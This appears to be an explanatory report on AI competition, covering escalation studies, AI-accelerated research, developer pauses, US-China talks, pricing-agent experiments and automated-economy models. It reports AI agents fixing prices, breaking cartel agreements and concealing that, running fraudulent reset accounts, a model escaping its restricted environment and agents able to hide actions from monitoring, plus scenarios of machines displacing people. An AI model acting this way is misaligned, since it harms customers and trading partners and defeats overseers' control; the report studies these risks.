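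Part of the gap comes from the two studies' different counting methods. Payne's games lasted about sixteen turns on average. A player with an independent 8% chance of making a nuclear choice on each turn would make at least one in 74% of sixteen-turn games. Payne's models also faced an opponent that reacted to them, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine rounds in a game where only one country has nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.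 It is dangerous for an adviser to change its answer when nothing about the rival has changed, but this danger differs from that of a competition that forces every participant to make the same move.

### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI's agents did security research for OpenAI when they looked for ways out of its systems. If AI takes over more of a developer's research, better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI. This positive feedback would make a race faster, but it could also occur in a company with no rivals.

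Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the speed of research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

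If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first took one year, the next three would take two, four and eight years, so progress would continue but slow down. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and after a first doubling of one year, an infinite number would fit into less than three and a half years in total. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as the time experiments take or the number of chips, would have to slow the process first.

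The calculation also assumes that no step needs a person. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast, however good the AI became. Even a loop with no people in it would depend on chips, electricity and money from outside, so it would fall well short of closed production. The owner could also switch it off, though it would lose more by doing so if its rivals had loops of their own.

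### The developers' pauses in 2026

In 2026, several developers had reasons to stop, and their responses are some evidence of how free they are to do so. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Such a pledge is hard to keep in a race because it binds a company whatever its rivals do. The change is therefore evidence that competitive pressure influences developers' decisions, although a company could also drop a pledge because it had come to think it unwise.

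Within months, however, developers did pause training. In August, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again after the September incident and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. Anthropic also paused some of its training during the year, and OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

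These decisions show that a developer in a race can stop. But most of the pauses were short, and each company was dealing with a problem in its own systems that could have harmed its business. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a lead gives up some of it for safety, so the model predicts brief pauses by a leading developer. A pause that let a rival overtake would be much stronger evidence that developers can resist competitive pressure.

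During the year, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to pace their work. These appeals show that some developers would like to go more slowly, but not that any of them could do so alone. Similarly, either of the two lenders would have willingly signed a letter asking both to keep their reviewers.

OpenAI's return to training also left some questions open. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. A developer that is able to pause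 training for 11 days may still be under pressure to resume before outsiders have checked its work.

### Washington and Beijing

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. States have no authority above them, so each looks after its own strength and has to worry about what the others might build. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, for instance with cyberattacks on its training or physical attacks on its data centres.

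In Richardson's equations, a believable threat of sabotage would raise the burden *a*, because every further step would bring a greater risk of losing the whole project. The threat could slow the race without an agreement. But a government would have to notice its rival's project and judge its purpose correctly, and an act of sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk while they continue to compete. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

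The channel could help governments distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. In Payne's games, a player saw its opponent's accidental escalation but could not tell that it was an accident. Similarly, if an AI agent broke into a foreign network on its own, the government there could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack. An early warning would at least offer an explanation, if the other side believed it. In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

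Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, had already said in some form that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

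A promise to involve people is hard to verify. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a recommendation is technically involved in the decision, and a rival can't easily tell whether the officer ever rejects one. Such a promise also leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes, which both still intend to do. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

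Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on the day of the meeting that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation and said in July that AI development should not be a solo performance by one country. This position also suits China's interests, because the United States is trying to keep China behind. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

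## What AI agents do when they compete in markets

Researchers can rerun a small simulated market many times to see whether it turns out the same way, which nobody can do with an arms race between states. In several recent experiments, AI agents set prices for rival sellers over many rounds without human approval. Some agents cut prices until nearly every seller went bankrupt. Others kept prices almost as high as a monopolist would.

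### Competitive and monopoly prices

Economists compare such results with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the equilibrium, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to maximize total profit.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard example in which two sellers pay $1 for each unit. Customers lean towards the cheaper seller, but some stay with the dearer one. The competitive price is then $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. The paper's demand formula gives these profits per 100 potential customers:

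| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 |
| Both charge $1.80 | $32.7 | $32.7 |
| A charges $1.61, B charges $1.80 | $36.4 | $22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |

A profit index puts the competitive profit at 0 and the monopoly profit at 1, and a price index does the same for prices. If both sellers charge $1.80, the price index is 0.73 but the profit index is about 0.9, because raising prices the last few cents to the monopoly level adds little profit.

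High prices are hard to sustain for the same reason the lenders' truce is. If two sellers both charge $1.80, one that cuts its price to $1.61 gains $3.7 in that round. If its rival then charges the competitive price permanently, the seller that undercut loses $10.5 in every later round. If the rival does nothing, undercutting is profitable every time. Collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level through the threat of punishing any seller that undercuts. Colluding sellers form a cartel, even if they never discussed prices.

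### Price wars

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents ran five firms that sold the same product to 50 consumers for 365 days. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and chose its price and how many units to order each day. A firm that ran out of cash left the market permanently. About 30 consumers shopped on an average day. In the main setting, each compared three firms picked at random and bought from the cheapest.

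The researchers ran this market three times with each of three models. Thirteen of the 15 firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash (87%) went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet firms settled on a price of about $1.94, while the Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Once most of their rivals had failed, the surviving firms could charge what they liked, and average prices ended at $3.42 with Gemini and $3.69 with GPT.

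Bankruptcies became more common when consumers could compare more firms. The reason is how much a price cut wins. If all five firms charge different prices, they divide the customers as follows:

| Firms each consumer compares | Cheapest firm | Second cheapest | Third cheapest | Two dearest firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% each |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | nothing |
| 5 | 100% | nothing | nothing | nothing |

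A consumer who sees only one firm will buy from it at any of these prices, so cutting its price attracts no extra customers. When consumers see all five firms, one that charges a cent more than the cheapest sells nothing that day and still pays its overheads. Being able to compare prices usually helps shoppers, but here it also helped put firms out of business, which left shoppers with fewer to compare.

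Karten and colleagues then replaced some of the firms with "stabilizing firms", which used the same model but had instructions never to sell below their full costs or follow rivals' prices down. They also reviewed their own best days before each decision. When consumers compared three firms and three of the five firms were stabilizing, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still failed. For GPT, this was worse than having no stabilizing firms. When all five were stabilizing, only one Gemini firm in 15 failed. But when consumers compared all five firms, more than 65% failed with every model, even if every firm was stabilizing.

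Training worked better than instructions. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a stabilizing firm through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. None of the ordinary firms in its markets survived before the training, compared with 68% afterwards, though these markets ran for only 32 days.

The price war did not depend on any one firm, since the others kept undercutting after each bankruptcy. But each bankruptcy left fewer firms to continue it. Only two Gemini firms survived the three runs, so at least one market must have ended with no sellers. The simulation also did not allow new firms to enter. In a real market, a firm that charged over three times its costs would attract new competitors, and the price war could restart for as long as investors were willing to fund it.

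The market was also unusually harsh. The paper's profit formula includes a daily tax of 5% of each firm's cash. Taken literally, this tax costs a new firm $25 on its first day, more than twelve times its overheads, and makes it nearly impossible to save for a bad month. The bankruptcy rates are therefore poor predictions for real shops, but comparing the models is still informative because all three faced the same tax.

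*Agent Bazaar* also tested fraud in a second market, where twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers and one dishonest agent controlled up to nine of the sellers' accounts. When bad reviews ruined an account's reputation, the agent dropped it and opened a new one with a good rating. Removing a single account therefore did not stop the fraud, though removing the agent would have. With nine dishonest accounts, the agent took only 10–17% of sellers' revenue, but buyers made about six bids a round, compared with ten when there were three dishonest accounts, and honest sellers also lost business.

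### Prices that stay high

Other experiments had the opposite result. In a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, two sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running score of how profitable each is in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to charge high prices and to punish price cuts. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found that agents built on large language models also kept prices above the competitive level, under several wordings of their instructions.

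Both studies mostly paired similar sellers. Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differed, using agents built on an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In each round, every agent saw up to 100 past rounds and set a new price. Each run lasted up to 1,000 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination ten times. They told "patient" agents to value the next round's profit at 95% of the present one's, and short-sighted agents to ignore the future.

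| Sellers | Average price | Compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | +22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | +10% |
| Two agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | +7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | $1.58 | +8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | +11% |
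| Five patient agents | $1.51 | +3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, because most differences between sellers lower the price and five sellers can't sustain collusion. Model size was an exception: when a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and the price stayed 21% above the competitive level.

The result for five sellers is weaker than it looks, because the paper compares every price with the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five, so $1.51 is about 15% above the competitive price, not 3%. Prices also hadn't settled when those runs ended. For three sellers, the formula gives a monopoly price of exactly $2.00, which is what the agents charged on average. They may have reached it by learning to cooperate, but $2.00 is also a round number and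 double the cost, so an agent could pick it without any strategy.

### Collusion or misjudgment

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that no measure of prices or profits can establish whether sellers are colluding. Collusion depends on what a seller would do if its rival cheated by cutting its price, and the record doesn't show this if neither seller ever cheats. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market and, in the copy, make one seller cut its price by 10% for a single round. Both versions use the same random draws, so later differences between them come almost entirely from the cut.

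When one seller cuts its price, a rival maximizing only its next-round profit would also lower its price, by roughly 30–45% of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the original cut is unprofitable. Q-learning programs clearly passed this test, responding to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large.

The test also distinguished two agents that looked identical when each played against a copy of itself. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small language model against different opponents. One opponent always copied the agent's last price, so the agent learned to keep its price high because the opponent would match any cut. The other opponent repeatedly undercut the agent, which learned to match the cuts. When each agent then played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and had a profit index of 0.96.

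Only the agents trained to match cuts were colluding. In the other pair, when one seller cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond and the first made more money. A newcomer could therefore have undercut those agents and taken their customers indefinitely. Even the collusion was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable and only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting opponent produced agents that reliably punished a 10% cut.

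Language models given instructions but no special training rarely colluded. Of nine such pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of its eight sessions. Several others wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Tran and Yu also multiplied all the prices by ten, which is like switching currencies and should not change the index for a real strategy. Six of the seven indices they checked changed, so those agents seem to have been reacting to the numbers themselves.

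Agents also misjudge prices where collusion is an unlikely explanation. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which 11 buyers and 11 sellers trade openly and the competitive price is $2.00. In the fifth round, Smith's human traders averaged $2.03, agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged $2.24, and those built on GPT-5.4 averaged $1.82, which is too low for the sellers to have formed a cartel. The larger models also missed more than a quarter of the possible gains from trade.

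Keppo and colleagues reply that customers pay the same high price whatever the reason for it, and that courts can't read executives' minds either. This is a fair point about harm to customers, but the reason affects how long high prices last and how to end them. A cartel can resist one seller that changes its mind, but agents that misjudge the market stop overcharging once their owners correct them or a better-informed rival arrives.

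Tran and Yu trained only small models, and most of their markets had two sellers. Their results are good evidence that high prices alone don't prove collusion, but they provide little evidence about whether stronger models would learn to collude.

### Prices that fall and recover

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer and sellers tied for the lowest price split them. Most ordinary pricing programs end up pricing near cost there. Language model agents did so only if their owners set them up in certain ways.

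When two agents competed after seeing the full history of everyone's prices and chose a new price each round, consumers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. Consumers kept 95% in markets where agents saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Further tests suggested that the difference came mainly from the information agents saw. In a gentler market, either hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history roughly halved the price index. So a firm can change how its agent competes without replacing the model.

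Firms also have a reason to adopt such agents. Agents that worked from summaries took 71–72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds against four common pricing programs, mostly by finding profitable prices just below the programs' prices. This puts competitive pressure on firms that keep their old programs. However, a different program, which could use its rival's prices, took 71% of the profit against an agent that saw the full history.

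In one run with three agents, the price rose and fell repeatedly. One agent raised its price, the others undercut it, and the price fell towards cost until an agent raised it again. Over most of the 300 rounds, the price ranged between 0.11, about the competitive level, and 0.35, just below the maximum of 0.36. This is the closest result here to self-sustaining competition, because no seller went bankrupt, no person had to restart the cycle, and each fall made a new rise worthwhile.

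But the evidence for it is thin. Bichler and colleagues ran this market only once and didn't test whether the cycle would continue without one of the agents. When they ran a market with four agents, the price reached the maximum by round 74 and stayed there. Two agents built on another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did alternate between restoring and undercutting a high price, so a cycle doesn't need three sellers. But a cycle between two sellers would end if either one left.

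### Agents that can make agreements

The agents in most of these experiments could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation made by the testing company Andon Labs, agents can email each other. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. In the Arena, several agents do this in the same place and compete for the same customers.

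Many AI agents have tried to fix prices. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 post, describes five runs in which Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price fixing. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted some of the proposals. GPT-5.5 accepted none, though it had joined price cartels in an earlier test. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that one plan was "technically collusion" but went ahead with it.

Agents that agreed on prices did not always cooperate. In a test that July, each agent paid $1.50 per bottled drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody should charge less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026). This reduced its margin on each bottle from 65 cents to 64 and undercut every agent that kept the agreement.

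The Japanese site TechFeed, citing a report by TechCrunch, says Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week. It also set itself up as a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is a more serious attempt at a cartel than an emailed promise, because a wholesaler can withdraw the discount from any rival that departs from those prices.

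It is less clear whether dishonest agents earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and performed worse in the Arena. If this were typical, markets would select for less scrupulous agents. But GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7, even though GPT-5.5 quoted prices honestly to suppliers and paid its refunds and Opus 4.7 did not. With so few runs, the differences in earnings may reflect each model's skill at running a shop more than its honesty.

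### From simulated markets to real ones

A simulation can show that a certain kind of agent is capable of a price war or a cartel, but it is much weaker evidence of how often either would happen. In *Agent Bazaar*, the failure rate in one market ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the model, and real markets would mix models, instructions and older software. The models also change every few months, so a result may apply to agents that few firms still use.

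The simulations also leave out most of what restrains real sellers. Firms that agree to fix prices can face prosecution, and a company whose agent wrote "technically collusion" in its records would have a strong reason to change the agent's instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that telling agents to avoid collusion affects their prices. But it may be unwise to assume that agents cheat only because they think the test is a game. TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a simulated business from a real one.

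Evidence from real markets is scarce and mostly concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised sellers' margins only where all the local competitors used them. This fits the simulations in which a mix of sellers kept prices lower. Many firms still set prices in other ways, so judging from today's markets could understate what happens once all of them use agents.

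### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer an older and much larger example of programs reacting to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the report that the two American market regulators published that autumn, events then went as follows:

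1. At 2:32 p.m., the fund company started a program that aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began to sell them again.
3. As other buyers withdrew, these traders increasingly sold to one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
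4. The rapid reselling increased the volume of trading, and the fund company's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover.

The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so one large seller could not keep prices falling once others were willing to buy. Many individual shares collapsed in a similar way a little later, some trading for as little as a cent, and the exchanges afterwards cancelled thousands of these trades.

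Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, although the market could no longer absorb their trades. Karten and colleagues compare their simulated price wars to the crash, which they treat as a case of positive feedback among traders that were each acting sensibly.

The two booksellers' programs, the undercutting Gemini firms and the fund company's program all reacted to a number that other programs were changing in response to them. They could do damage without any plan to do so and without a person approving each step. They stopped for different reasons. One bookseller corrected a price, most of the Gemini firms ran out of money, and a rule that people had written in advance stopped the crash by pausing trading for five seconds. A person who needed even one minute to understand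 the crash would have acted too late.

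## Whether production could run without people

The agents in those experiments set prices for goods that none of them had made, and the researchers supplied the customers. Real firms depend on people as both workers and customers. Two stories describe how an economy might stop needing people in either role.

### The battery company and the Production Web

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm, because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the company ends up making batteries only for trucks that carry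 raw materials between other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could keep building mines, railways and factories even though no human consumer wanted any of it.

Alexander raises an objection to his own scenario, which is that every company should trace back to something a person wants, because the first companies sold to people and later ones arose to supply those companies. Similarly, every share should trace back to a person who put up money. He thinks a closed loop could form only by accident, or if somebody rich chose to pay for one.

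In Alexander's example of a loop, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can keep expanding whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots. Alexander admits he doesn't know whether a whole economy could work this way.

He also considers gradual drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a shopper, and each slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something no shopper has any use for. But each customer along the chain can refuse to pay for what it doesn't want, which should correct many errors before they add up.

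Critch tells his Production Web story in four versions:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers and later engineers. Companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers and later managers. |
| Banks adapt | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business. Countries with strict rules fall behind countries with loose ones. |
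| Software organisations | Organisations that consist only of code make deals by email. In the second year, they start building factories that build more factories. |

In every version, the automated companies gradually start supplying one another with materials, buildings, power and robots until they need nothing from outside. People enjoy very cheap goods for a while, but by the time they want to stop the companies, they can't. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

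All four versions of Critch's story assume that the companies can make everything they need, which is the hardest part of running without people. Critch's companies sell to people until quite late, while Alexander's end up with no human customers. Whether companies can make all their own inputs is therefore a separate question from whether they need human customers.

### Replacing what wears out

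In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief drew up tables of what American industries bought from one another, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production. Their methods test whether a set of industries can replace what it uses up.

An invented economy has two industries, which make machines and energy:

| Used up | To make one machine | To produce one unit of energy |
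|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 4 | 0.1 |

These four numbers form a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, here called λ, is the share of their own output that the industries use up when they produce the two goods in the same proportions as they consume them. It is the larger solution of

(λ − 0.3)(λ − 0.1) = 4 × 0.04,

which is about 0.61. The industries use up 61% as much as they produce, so if they reinvest everything, they can grow by a factor of 1/0.61, or about 1.63, in each period.

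For example, the economy might start with 100 machines and 781 units of energy. It wears out 49 machines making new machines and the other 51 producing energy. At the end of the period, it has 163 machines and 1,275 units of energy.

If a machine takes 12 units of energy instead of 4, and a unit of energy wears out 0.09 of a machine instead of 0.04, the eigenvalue rises to about 1.24 and the industries use up more than they produce. An economy that starts with 100 machines and 1,049 units of energy has only 80 machines and 843 units one period later. It keeps shrinking unless somebody adds machines or energy from outside.

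The economy could have survived either change alone. These two industries can sustain themselves as long as the energy per machine multiplied by the machines per unit of energy is no more than 0.63, which is (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1). The product is 0.16 in the original economy, 0.48 if only the first number changes and 0.36 if only the second does, but 1.08 if both change. Whether production can sustain itself therefore depends on all the industries together, and an improvement in one can make up for another's weakness. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 would be enough, because closed production has to replace its inputs but doesn't have to grow.

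In the next version of the example, each new machine needs a safety inspection that only people can do, and the inspectors can do 1,000 per period. The economy grows as before, from 100 machines to 163, 267, 436 and 711. In the fifth period it could make 1,162, but it has to stop at 1,000 because the inspectors can only check that many. If the inspectors leave, it can't make any new machines, and energy production ends when the last machines wear out.

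An input's share of the cost is a poor measure of how much production depends on it, since a required inspection might cost almost nothing compared with the machine. Better tools could let inspectors check ten times as many machines, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000, but production would still depend on the inspectors. Von Neumann counted the workers' food among the inputs, so his economy could replace itself with people inside it, whereas closed production has to replace itself without people.

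AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* is optimistic that production could run without people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) It argues that the chips and robot parts that replace workers are more goods for the economy to produce, and that a humanoid robot needs much the same kinds of parts as a car. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

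The arithmetic is right, since $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of such work. But the calculation compares the robot's price with a wage, and today's price pays for the work of miners, engineers and chip makers. To pass the input test, robots would have to do all of that work too, and build more robots than wore out in the process.

### Machines as customers

If machines could make everything, Korinek argues, production would not need people to buy the goods either. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume, and machines as objects that people invest in. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats the two alike. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity, as he puts it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. An automated firm that buys electricity and spare parts for its machines creates demand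 just as a person who buys bread does.

In the model, a population grows if each member absorbs more than it needs for subsistence and shrinks if each absorbs less. Some resource T, such as land, is in fixed supply. Korinek's example gives total output as

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

where L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α measures the importance of the fixed resource. In a steady state, people and machines together absorb exactly what they produce. The absorption frontier is the set of all the combinations of people and machines that the economy can support in this way.

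To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose T is 100, α is ½, a person's productivity is 1, and every person and every machine needs one unit of output per period.

| Machines | People supported if a machine's productivity is 1.5 | People supported if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 67 | 60 | 133 |
| 150 | 0 | 118 |
| 200 | impossible | 100 |
| 400 | impossible | 0 |

With a productivity of 1.5, the first machine adds only 0.75 units of output because it shares the land with everyone else. It uses 1 unit, so people are better off without it. With a productivity of 4, the first machine adds 2 units, and adding machines helps people until there are about 67 machines. After that, each additional machine uses more than it adds, and people and machines compete for what the land can support.

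The economy's place on the frontier depends on who controls the resources. At the point that supports the most people, machines get only their upkeep, and people receive everything else, including all the income from land. The machines could still be legally free, a condition Korinek calls "emancipated but broke". At the other end of the frontier, machines produce only for machines. According to the Darden School, Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible".

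Machines could move along the frontier if they were more productive or more patient than people and so accumulated more property. Korinek adds that they could do so outside the market, by outwitting people or using force, and gives computer viruses as an example of something that absorbs resources without owning any.

If machines keep becoming more productive, both human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

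- people keep all the property
- machines have no use for the scarce resources that people's goods require
- machines need some product that only human labour can provide

The inspectors in the earlier example would satisfy the third condition. The dependence on people that keeps production from becoming self-sufficient also protects their place in the economy.

Korinek's result shows what could exist but doesn't establish that competition would lead there. The economists Ely and Szentes studied that question with a model of self-copying machines. Korinek's formula adds human and machine labour together, which assumes that machines can do every job. It also follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises and falls with the food supply, whereas birth rates in rich countries have fallen as incomes have risen. The competition for land doesn't depend on that last assumption, because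 even a fixed number of people would become poorer if machines outbid them for land.

### Profit without human labour

McAllester (2026) argues in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* that production without workers could still serve people. The argument uses a theorem from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who developed linear programming to plan production.

The economy has a list of processes, each of which turns some goods into others, and a supply of natural resources such as land. The goal is to produce the goods worth the most to human consumers at market prices. Some goods, such as the engines that go into cars, never reach consumers directly and so have no consumer price. Kantorovich's theorem gives them "shadow prices". A production plan is optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, exactly when there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks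 even and no idle process could make a profit. Firms that expand when they make profits and contract when they make losses can therefore arrive at the plan an ideal planner would choose.

The earlier example of machines and energy illustrates these prices. Suppose that people buy only energy, at $1 a unit, and that producing each unit also takes one plot of land. A machine then costs $5.71, which covers $1.71 for the 0.3 of a machine that wears out and $4 for energy. Producing a unit of energy uses up 23 cents' worth of machines and 10 cents' worth of energy. The remaining 67 cents goes to the landowner, and no firm makes a profit.

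No human works in this economy, so people can buy energy only if they own the land or receive some of the rent. McAllester sets fairness aside but notes that purchases would reflect human wishes better if everyone had the same basic income.

These prices would also put Alexander's steel and robot companies out of business if consumers would pay for other uses of their iron ore. The two companies would sell only to each other but have to buy ore from outside, so at least one would lose money. The loop could survive if somebody covered the losses, or if the companies owned the mine and ignored what they could earn by selling the ore.

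McAllester's theorem is compatible with Korinek's machine-only economy. McAllester assumes that only purchases by people count as the purpose of production. If machines had money and their purchases counted too, the same competition would lead firms to serve machines just as efficiently. Whom production serves depends on who owns the land and other scarce resources, and profit-seeking alone doesn't determine that.

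McAllester also acknowledges that the theorem describes a static economy with simple linear processes. A real economy would keep changing, so the system adjusting production would have to keep measuring what people wanted. That system might have what he calls "alignment vulnerabilities", flaws that let production drift away from human wishes.

### Savings, trade and teamwork

Automation also needs investment, and workers' savings fund some of it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can finance itself without those savings. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and "artificial labour" (AI and robots that do human work) cover the investment that further automation requires.

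In an invented example, an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and save 3, while the owners of capital and artificial labour receive 40 and save 18. Automation needs an investment of 20 a year, so it still depends on the workers' savings. Later, the owners receive 50 and save 22.5, while the investment needed has risen to 22. The owners' savings now cover the full investment, and would do so even if total output had fallen to 98. For breakaway to last, each advance in automation has to raise the owners' savings by enough to pay for the next one.

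Automation can also undermine itself if it cuts workers' incomes, and so their savings, before owners save enough to make up the difference. This resembles the layoff trap, except that the economy runs short of investment instead of customers.

Edhan and Hellman distinguish financial independence from machines' ability to reproduce themselves physically, which the input test measures. Production would not be closed even if machines had both, because the owners who save could still be people, and they could decide to spend the money on luxuries instead. Edhan and Hellman's model treats the share of income that each group saves as fixed, so it can't be used to predict whether the owners would do this.

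*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models trade between people and more capable AI agents. In the model, everyone spends a constant share of their money on each seller forever and cares only about the long-run result. Money they spend on others comes back only if others buy from them.

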